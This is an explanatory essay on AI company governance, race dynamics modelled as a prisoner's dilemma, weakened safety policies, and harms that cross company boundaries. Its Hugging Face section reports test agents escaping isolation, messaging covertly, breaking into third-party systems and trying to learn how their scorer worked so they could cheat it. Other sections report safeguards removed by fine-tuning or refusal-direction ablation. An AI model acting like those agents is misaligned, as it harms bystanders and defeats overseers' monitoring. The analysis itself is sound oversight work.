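| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | Cannot set strategy, and can lose a vote over one seat | Has appointed directors, but is not known to have stopped a release |
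| Public benefit corporation status | Lets directors put safety ahead of profit | Does not force them to | No publicly known case over a release |
| Whistleblower policies | Give staff a way to report concerns | Managers may ignore the report | Some staff have raised concerns, with mixed results |

Public benefit status mainly protects directors who want to be careful. If they delayed a model for safety reasons, shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over the lost profit. The status does much less to restrain careless directors. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and the public interest, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone without shares who is harmed by a model would have to rely on other laws.

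Whistleblower policies address a different problem, that the board may never hear bad news. They work only if staff can speak without losing their savings. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the report and later published a policy on raising concerns. But a policy cannot make managers act on what they hear. OpenAI staff had warned about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in.

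### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. The listing gave outside shareholders very little power over the company's managers, although a listing often increases that power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

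If every other shareholder voted for a faster release schedule, they would have 49.9% of the votes and lose. Selling more ordinary shares would not change this, because the founders' share always carries 50.1% of the votes. The main exception is that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from a hostile takeover or an impatient investment fund. It also prevents outside shareholders from forcing the company to slow down if they think it is too reckless, so its caution depends on the founders and the trustees.

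Investors can still exert pressure through the share price. Employees can now see every day what their shares are worth, and may watch the price fall when the company announces a delay. Anthropic may also need to raise more money, which is easier when the price is high. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of Anthropic's duty to the public. If they do, Anthropic's caution will visibly lower its share price.

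Mowshowitz thought the prospectus already showed signs of this pressure. He wrote that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would pace its development only if the whole industry did.

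Anthropic's listing does add one outside check, since US law penalises companies that mislead investors. This gives the company a strong reason to disclose problems it might otherwise leave out of its publicity. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

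But the law requires these disclosures to protect people who might lose money on the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them. A company can warn investors about a risk and still take it, and the existing kind of prospectus is unlikely to restrain a release that is profitable for shareholders but dangerous for other people.

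### A game between two rivals

Even a company with ideal governance has to consider what its competitors will do. A simple game helps show why. Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model for longer or rush it out. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | B tests longer | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
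| A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between testing a model and rushing its release, with higher numbers representing better outcomes. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. A gets 1 more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both rush and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if they both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to test does not solve it, because A would gain by breaking the promise even if A were certain that B would keep it.

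A penalty of more than 1 for rushing makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, if the rival tests, A gets 2.5 by rushing, instead of 4, and 3 by testing. If the rival rushes, A gets 0.5 by rushing and 1 by testing.

The penalty has to be larger if companies can expect to get away with rushing. If only one rushed launch in four comes to light, the penalty must be more than 4, because a company will expect to pay it only a quarter of the time. Real penalties are small compared with the money at stake. SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes.

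Suppose an accident caused by one company would hurt the whole industry, because customers would lose trust in AI or governments would restrict it. A company that rushes while the other tests might then get only 2.5 instead of 4, even without a formal penalty. If A expects B to test, A does better by testing too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. The same is true for B, so mutual testing is stable.

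Mutual rushing is stable as well, since a company that expects its rival to rush still gets 2 by rushing and only 1 by testing. Everything depends on how much the companies trust each other. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will test. A's average result is:

- from testing, 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q
- from rushing, 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

Testing is better for A when 1 + 2q is greater than 2 + 0.5q, which means that q, the chance that B tests, must be above two-thirds. In this version of the game, then, enough trust in B is sufficient for A to test. This condition is harder to meet with more companies. Suppose A has five rivals, each 90% likely to test, and that a single rusher would do as much harm to A as B did in the two-company game. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five test is only 59%, which is below two-thirds, so A should rush.

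Repeating the game can discourage rushing even in the original version, where a company that rushes alone gets 4. If each company stops testing as soon as the other is caught rushing, a company that rushes gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Rushing is then not worth it if the company cares enough about later rounds and expects its rival to notice. But the later losses will not deter a company that believes whoever wins the current round will stay ahead permanently.

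### Which game AI companies are playing

Companies' statements don't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rush even if its rivals slowed down, or whether each would slow down if the others did. In both cases, they would rather all test than all rush. When Amodei, Altman and Musk all said in September 2026 that AI development needed to slow down, they may have been sincere and still have intended to rush if the others slowed down first. How a company acts after a rival slows down is better evidence. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 while Anthropic carried on, which is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma but also with Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were already good enough.

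Anthropic's business plan fits the prisoner's dilemma better. Mowshowitz describes its core as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If each model helps build the next, a short lead could grow into a long one. A company would then gain a lot by rushing while its rivals waited, and it would have good reason to fear being the only one to wait.

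The more hopeful version requires accidents to be expensive for the industry as a whole. The accidents of 2026 led the companies to sign the Joint Commitment at the White House, but they did not scare investors away. Anthropic sold $93.5 billion of shares a few months after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. On this evidence, the prisoner's dilemma fits better for now, at least for decisions about when to release a model. A much worse accident could make the industry more cooperative.

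### How companies have loosened their rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case because Anthropic explained why it changed the policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with the models' abilities, regardless of what competitors were doing. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish more about its risks.

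The new wording makes a pause depend on whether Anthropic's own leaders judge the risk to be serious and the company to be ahead of its rivals. If they thought the company was in second place, this promise would not require them to stop, even if they found the risk very serious.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities. If a test result could force the company into a ruinous delay, the people interpreting the test had a strong reason to find that the model had passed. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions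 under this pressure.

When a company applies strict rules to itself, the consequence attached to a test makes it harder for the company to be honest about the result. Removing the consequence makes honesty easier, and Anthropic's risk reports have been fairly candid. But removing it also takes away much of the reason for the test, which was to stop the company when a model was too dangerous. Another solution would be to keep the consequence and have someone outside the company interpret the result.

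Some critics had expected this. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They thought investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that got in the way of returns, even at a company that sincerely cared about safety.

Other companies made some of their safeguards conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In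 a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already created the same danger.

The case for clauses that let a company relax its rules to match a competitor is that withholding a model achieves little when customers can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But these clauses make every company's rules depend on the least careful company. They also reduce the trust that mutual testing requires, since each company knows its rivals have reserved the right to relax their rules.

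Companies can also keep a rule but give staff less time to apply it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test some models, compared with several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, but experts still need time to look for unexpected dangers. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) treats the shorter tests as a response to competition.

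Gallagher works for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and describes three releases in which companies interpreted their rules generously:

- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
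- Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework called for new safety evaluations after a material improvement. Google at first pointed to those it had done on the earlier model, and later said it had done more.
- xAI's rules barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week after publishing them, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

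The xAI case is the clearest, because the company set a numerical limit and then released a model well above it. The other two depend more on interpretation. The three cases don't show how often companies bend their rules, because the Midas Project looks for violations. But in each case, the company faced an unclear rule or an awkward result and chose the interpretation that let it sell the model.

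Companies sometimes keep a rule even when it hurts them commercially. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court that autumn. The company gave up government business and accepted a serious political risk to keep a limit on how customers use its models, but giving up one customer, even a very large one, is different from falling behind every rival.

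### Would stopping alone make anyone safer?

The companies' main reply is that a careful developer that stops alone would let a less careful one take the lead. The careful developer would earn less, lose researchers and have less influence over common standards. It would also be less able to study the most advanced models, which most need safety research. A company with weaker safeguards would then release models with the same dangerous abilities a few months later.

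A permanent halt by Anthropic could well leave less careful companies in the lead. The June 2026 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic a C+, while xAI and DeepSeek each got an F.

The argument that a careful company must keep going because worse rivals would overtake it is weaker for shorter delays. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and was still one of the leaders two months later. Every company can also make this argument, because each can name a rival it considers worse, and if they all act on it, they all rush. When a careful company releases a powerful model, it puts pressure on its rivals to catch up, so its decision to continue may speed up the race it was using as a justification.

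The commercial pressure against pausing depends largely on how far ahead a company is and how long it would need to stop. A leader with a six-month advantage could spend two months on testing and still be ahead, while a company level with three others would risk falling behind. Anthropic's revised policy reflects this difference by promising a delay only when the company is in the lead. That promise offers little protection when several companies are close together, because each can say that it is not clearly ahead.

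### Proposals for shared limits

Companies under too much commercial pressure to stop alone could agree to stop together. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and move those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

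An agreement like this needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. If it gives the three words of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words.

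Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that a company can calculate before turning the model into a product. On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

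His last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore keep the model's perplexity just above the agreed floor while improving it in other ways. A limit like this is also easier to game than most tests, because the company only has to make its model look worse than it is.

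Kaplan's reply is still encouraging. Two close rivals have now published comparable figures about their models, which gives each a little more reason to trust the other. But a better measure and more trust would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company gains by breaking the agreement even if everyone else keeps it. The companies would also need someone to judge whether safeguards were adequate and a penalty for going ahead without them.

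### The competition-law problem

An agreement between rivals to delay their products may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers usually suffer when competitors agree to offer less. A safety motive does not automatically excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not legally defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

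Companies that are allowed to agree on the pace of technology might delay improvements that would cost them money. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it.

AI companies can share testing methods and information about threats with little legal risk, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do, and each can safely decide on its own to adopt a published standard. They can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a particular plan. A joint promise not to release models above a certain level is riskier, and the president's presence at a signing would not make it lawful.

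Congress could remove the problem with a law. Thomas points out that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority sets common standards for more than 3,000 competing stockbroking firms without breaking competition law, because it has a basis in statute. He proposes a similar body for AI that companies would have to join. Until then, competition law is a fair explanation for why companies have not agreed on a joint pause, but not for why any one of them shortens its own tests, since it doesn't stop a company from being careful by itself.

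### Lobbying over AI laws

A company that wants to test for longer but fears its rivals should welcome a law that makes everyone test. In the game, an effective law raises each company's result from 2 to 3. Companies' lobbying is therefore a useful check on whether they mean what they say about competition.

AI developers have a mixed record on supporting outside regulation. In 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for global regulation of AI. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and allowed lawsuits against them over some failures. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said the bill's benefits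 probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder law that California passed a year later, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher found this much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had therefore supported a law that holds companies to their commitments, then complied with a document that left less to enforce. This was legal, and most company lawyers would probably have advised it.

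The companies and their backers also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from supporters including Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI rules. AI companies do not all lobby for the same policies, and some see an advantage in rules that others oppose.

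The case for a single federal law is reasonable, since fifty different sets of state rules would be expensive to follow and might not make anyone safer, but it depends on what the law would contain. According to Gallagher, the White House's recommendations of 20 March 2026 called on Congress to override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. A company that supports overriding state laws on those terms is asking to remove the few penalties that now apply to both itself and its rivals. Its support is hard to reconcile with the claim that only competition prevents it from being more careful.

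## Harms that spread beyond one company's product

A developer could resist every commercial pressure, follow its own rules perfectly, and still leave some people unprotected. Most of those rules concern how the company's product behaves with the company's own customers. Harm can get past them in four ways:

- A model damages people or organisations that never used it.
- Someone combines tools and platforms from several companies, each of which sees only part of the misuse.
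- Another firm builds on the model and changes how it behaves.
- People download the model's weights, and its maker has no control over their copies.

A company can prevent a lot of damage to bystanders by running its own tests more carefully, but it has much less power over what happens on another company's platform or a stranger's computer.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Of these problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had weaker safeguards than the ones customers use, because the company was trying to measure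 what they could do. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the activity.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But during training in May, agents found ways round both restrictions, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 5 July the security team began repairing an internal service that agents had overloaded, but those in charge did not realise that agents had been using it to communicate. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

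Over the next few days, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Later they broke into one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and publicly admitted this the day after.

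OpenAI later suffered some of the consequences itself, through delayed research and a lawsuit from California. No rule about releasing models would have protected Hugging Face or Modal's customer, because the main model was never released to the public. A rule against malicious customers wouldn't have helped either, since no human had asked for the attack.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, investigated why the agents had done it. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

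The agents attacked another company mainly to help them cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had worked out how to produce the answers within four hours. But they worried that the automatic scorer would notice they had cheated, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

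The investigation is good evidence about the agents' motives, but its agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. It also covered almost nothing outside 7–13 July. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped the agents. The Decoder reported that METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings.

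### The missing monitor and the staff warnings

OpenAI's internal software for monitoring models' written reasoning should have caught the attack. The company already used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

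That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after the break-in and knew by then what to look for. But one agent wrote plainly in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF", meaning Hugging Face, and added that this was potentially outside the intended scope. Even a fairly crude monitor might have caught that if OpenAI had switched one on.

Better communication between teams might have prevented the attack even earlier. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to the signs its staff saw in May, and has since written clearer rules about who must act on a warning and who can stop a test.

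Two employees had warned executives about this gap months before the break-in. They wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprinted the *New York Times* report. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

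These emails are stronger evidence than most of the warnings that usually turn up after an accident at a large company, because the senders identified the control that later failed and the *Times* saw the messages. In their reply, the executives also cited the release schedule as their reason for continuing. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, OpenAI answered that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Those channels may well work for many reports, but they did not result in these tests being monitored.

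Some staff had worried about security for much longer. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that employees had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Those employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal information about OpenAI's technology. This is a different danger from agents breaking out, but some of the employees had a similar impression that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

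Staff may now find it harder to speak up. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, that is a problem whatever the reason for the dismissals, because bystanders like Hugging Face rely on insiders to notice a dangerous test.

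Tests by companies other than OpenAI have also harmed outsiders. Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Irregular, a testing contractor, had mistakenly given the model internet access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said the same mistake by Irregular caused three of its own incidents. One contractor's error therefore got past the internal controls of two competing developers. Irregular has fixed the problem and is working on new standards for safe testing.

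### Misuse that combines several companies' tools

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The operators of the Russian campaign ran an organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Center's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of their false claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them.

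The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The earliest dated from July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced the bans. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which few people seem to have noticed.

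OpenAI could see what the operators typed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russian group typed mostly internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see the group making campaign material. Such reports are a good source on how a campaign works, but they are less reliable about its success because people writing to their boss have a reason to exaggerate.

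OpenAI was in a much worse position to see the rest. Editors received the pitches, social media companies could count who read and shared the articles, and the Center's employees knew what work it had asked them to do. OpenAI linked the Russian campaign to a known organisation but did not attribute it to a specific group, and it did not identify the people behind the Iranian one. Each party had part of the evidence, and much of it looked harmless, since most requests to polish an article about foreign policy are innocent.

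A ban also takes away only one of the campaign's tools. It does not close a research centre, sack its staff or withdraw a published article. Both groups had hidden their location with VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, and could therefore try to open new accounts or use another company's model.

Even so, OpenAI found the operations, warned the authorities and published its findings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the campaigns 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity, its first public cases of what it considers high impact. Without OpenAI's monitoring, the campaigns might have lasted longer.

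In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI and Meta each acted on their own products. OpenAI acted against an Israeli operation that used its models to write comments and articles for Facebook, Instagram and X, and Meta banned the firm behind it, Stoic, from its platforms. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told KQED that AI helps such groups produce more text but does not solve their main problem, which is reaching people in a credible way. If he is right, social media companies and editors can often do more to stop a campaign than the company whose model wrote the text.

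Responsibility for fake sexual images is divided in a similar way. In January 2024, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X and other platforms. The technology site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members recommended Microsoft's image generator, Designer, and traded tips for getting around its filters. According to the Verge, one post stayed up on X for about 17 hours and had more than 45 million views. X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name.

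Microsoft said it could not reproduce the images, but within days it tightened Designer, which would make similar pictures harder to create with the tool. Microsoft could not delete the existing images from X. X could delete them but could not stop people from making more, and neither company ran the Telegram group. Swift had never agreed to the rules of the tool that people used against her. She had far more influence over these companies than most victims do.

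### When another firm changes the model

Many companies build products on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They write its instructions, connect it to their software, and sometimes fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). The model the public uses may then behave rather differently from the one the developer tested for safety.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which it complied with a wide range of dangerous requests. Harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less severely. A firm that makes a homework assistant could therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident while trying to make it friendlier.

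The experiment is old, and a developer can screen customers' training examples for harmful content. But this screening does not prevent the problems that harmless examples can cause. To be sure that every customer's version is safe, the developer would have to repeat its safety tests on each one.

A model's behaviour can change a great deal without further training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell, in the largest case more than 100-fold, when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This result is less reassuring for people who use the same model through another company's product, since that company may have replaced those instructions and that software with its own. OpenAI did not measure the rate in such products, so the size of this risk is unclear.

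Each company can also assume that another is responsible. The developer may expect the firm to test the finished product, while the firm may think the developer has already made the model safe. Both could follow their own rules and still give customers a product that nobody has tested as a whole.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs its own model can watch how people use it, ban accounts and improve filters quickly. It can do none of this with a copy that somebody has downloaded. In August 2024 the AI company Runway removed an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from its page on Hugging Face, but other people already had copies and kept sharing them.

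Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this with 13 open models without retraining them. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test for dangerous abilities and leave some knowledge out of the training data. After publication, it can do little to enforce its usage policy.

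Downloadable models also have safety benefits. Outside researchers can study them without asking permission, and a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to an AI company. These benefits are strongest for models too weak to cause severe harm, but downloadable models keep getting stronger. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that many other developers' models, including open ones, would soon match the abilities its agents had shown in the break-in. A company that restricts its own model therefore mostly gives defenders more time to repair their systems.

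Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, competitors can train a new model on the original's answers, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that they would share information about Chinese attempts to take their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The three companies are competitors, but copying threatens the revenue of all of them, so cooperating on this was easier than cooperating on a joint delay would be.

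### How much misuse moves elsewhere

If one company blocks a request, the user can try another company's product or download a model. This makes it hard to tell how much harm a safeguard prevents.

Suppose people make 100 attempts at misuse, and 60 of them go to a company that blocks 54. The company can truthfully report that it blocks 90% of the attempts it receives. But if 80% of those blocked attempts then succeed elsewhere, about 43 of the 54 still do harm. The company has kept about 11 of the original 100 attempts from doing harm.

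The result depends heavily on the displacement rate, as the same example shows with other rates:

| Blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere | Attempts prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| 20% | 43 |
| 50% | 27 |
| 80% | 11 |
| All | 0 |

At 80% displacement, a better filter would hardly help. If the company blocked 99% of attempts instead of 90%, it would block 59.4 but prevent only 11.9, about one more than before. If displacement fell to 70%, the original filter would prevent 16.2, about five more. A company with good filters may therefore do more for public safety by helping its rivals improve theirs, although competition gives it little reason to do so.

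Common standards would prevent far more. If every provider blocked 90% of attempts and each blocked person tried one other provider, 10 of the 100 would succeed on the first try, 9 would succeed on the second, and 81 would fail. But a single provider without filters could undo much of this, because persistent people would eventually find it.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people blocked by one AI company move to another company's product. A company can't usually see what users do after it blocks them, though it sometimes finds out by chance, as when Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the operation to a group whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before, and called this a striking example of how such groups "can hop between models". The group evidently continued after the ban, but this one case doesn't show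 how many others gave up.

Research on ordinary crime suggests that displacement is often smaller than people fear. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. It found signs of displacement in 26% of 574 observations and a fall in nearby crime in 27%. These percentages show how often some displacement occurred, not what share of crimes moved, so they cannot replace the 80% in the example. Displacement may also be greater with chatbots, because switching to another chatbot is much easier than finding another street to burgle.

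Online communities are a closer comparison. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two groups that moved from Reddit to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. After the move, both became much less active, but one showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

Having to find another tool after a refusal probably deters much casual misuse. A teenager who impulsively wants to make a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the first app refuses and the alternative requires installing software, but a state-backed group with a budget and a deadline will probably keep looking. A company's safeguards are therefore likely to prevent a larger share of careless or impulsive misuse than of determined misuse, which may be more dangerous. Still, even a determined group loses time, and each new account or tool it uses gives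 someone another chance to notice the group.

### What companies can do together

Companies can reduce displacement by warning each other and recognising the same harmful material. The three main ways of doing this all leave out people who matter.

| Shared remedy | What it can do | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Warn developers about flaws in models, attacks on them and dangerous abilities | Non-members, including xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Hugging Face |
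| Databases of known harmful files | Help platforms find copies of a file that someone has already reported | Sites that do not take part, and messages that a platform cannot read |
| Content labels | Help people see where an image, video or recording came from | People who run a downloaded model without labels, and platforms that remove or ignore labels |

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that, under their 2025 agreement to share information, they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. If one member learns of a jailbreak, the others can test for it the next day, which should reduce the displacement of misuse from one member's models to another's.

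But much of the harm described above would not clearly fit the agreement. The Iranian operators who asked ChatGPT to polish articles were not attacking the model, and it needed no dangerous ability to help them. OpenAI's investigators have relied on more public sources for such cases. In its first report on influence operations, published in 2024, OpenAI credited years of detailed reporting by social media platforms and independent researchers.

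Sharing is also voluntary, and the Forum distinguishes it from incident reporting, where a company tells an authority after something has gone wrong. The Forum would have been an imperfect way to warn about OpenAI's agents in May 2026, since Hugging Face is not a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. That would help most if it included companies with weak safeguards, although members may hesitate to give working jailbreaks to a careless rival.

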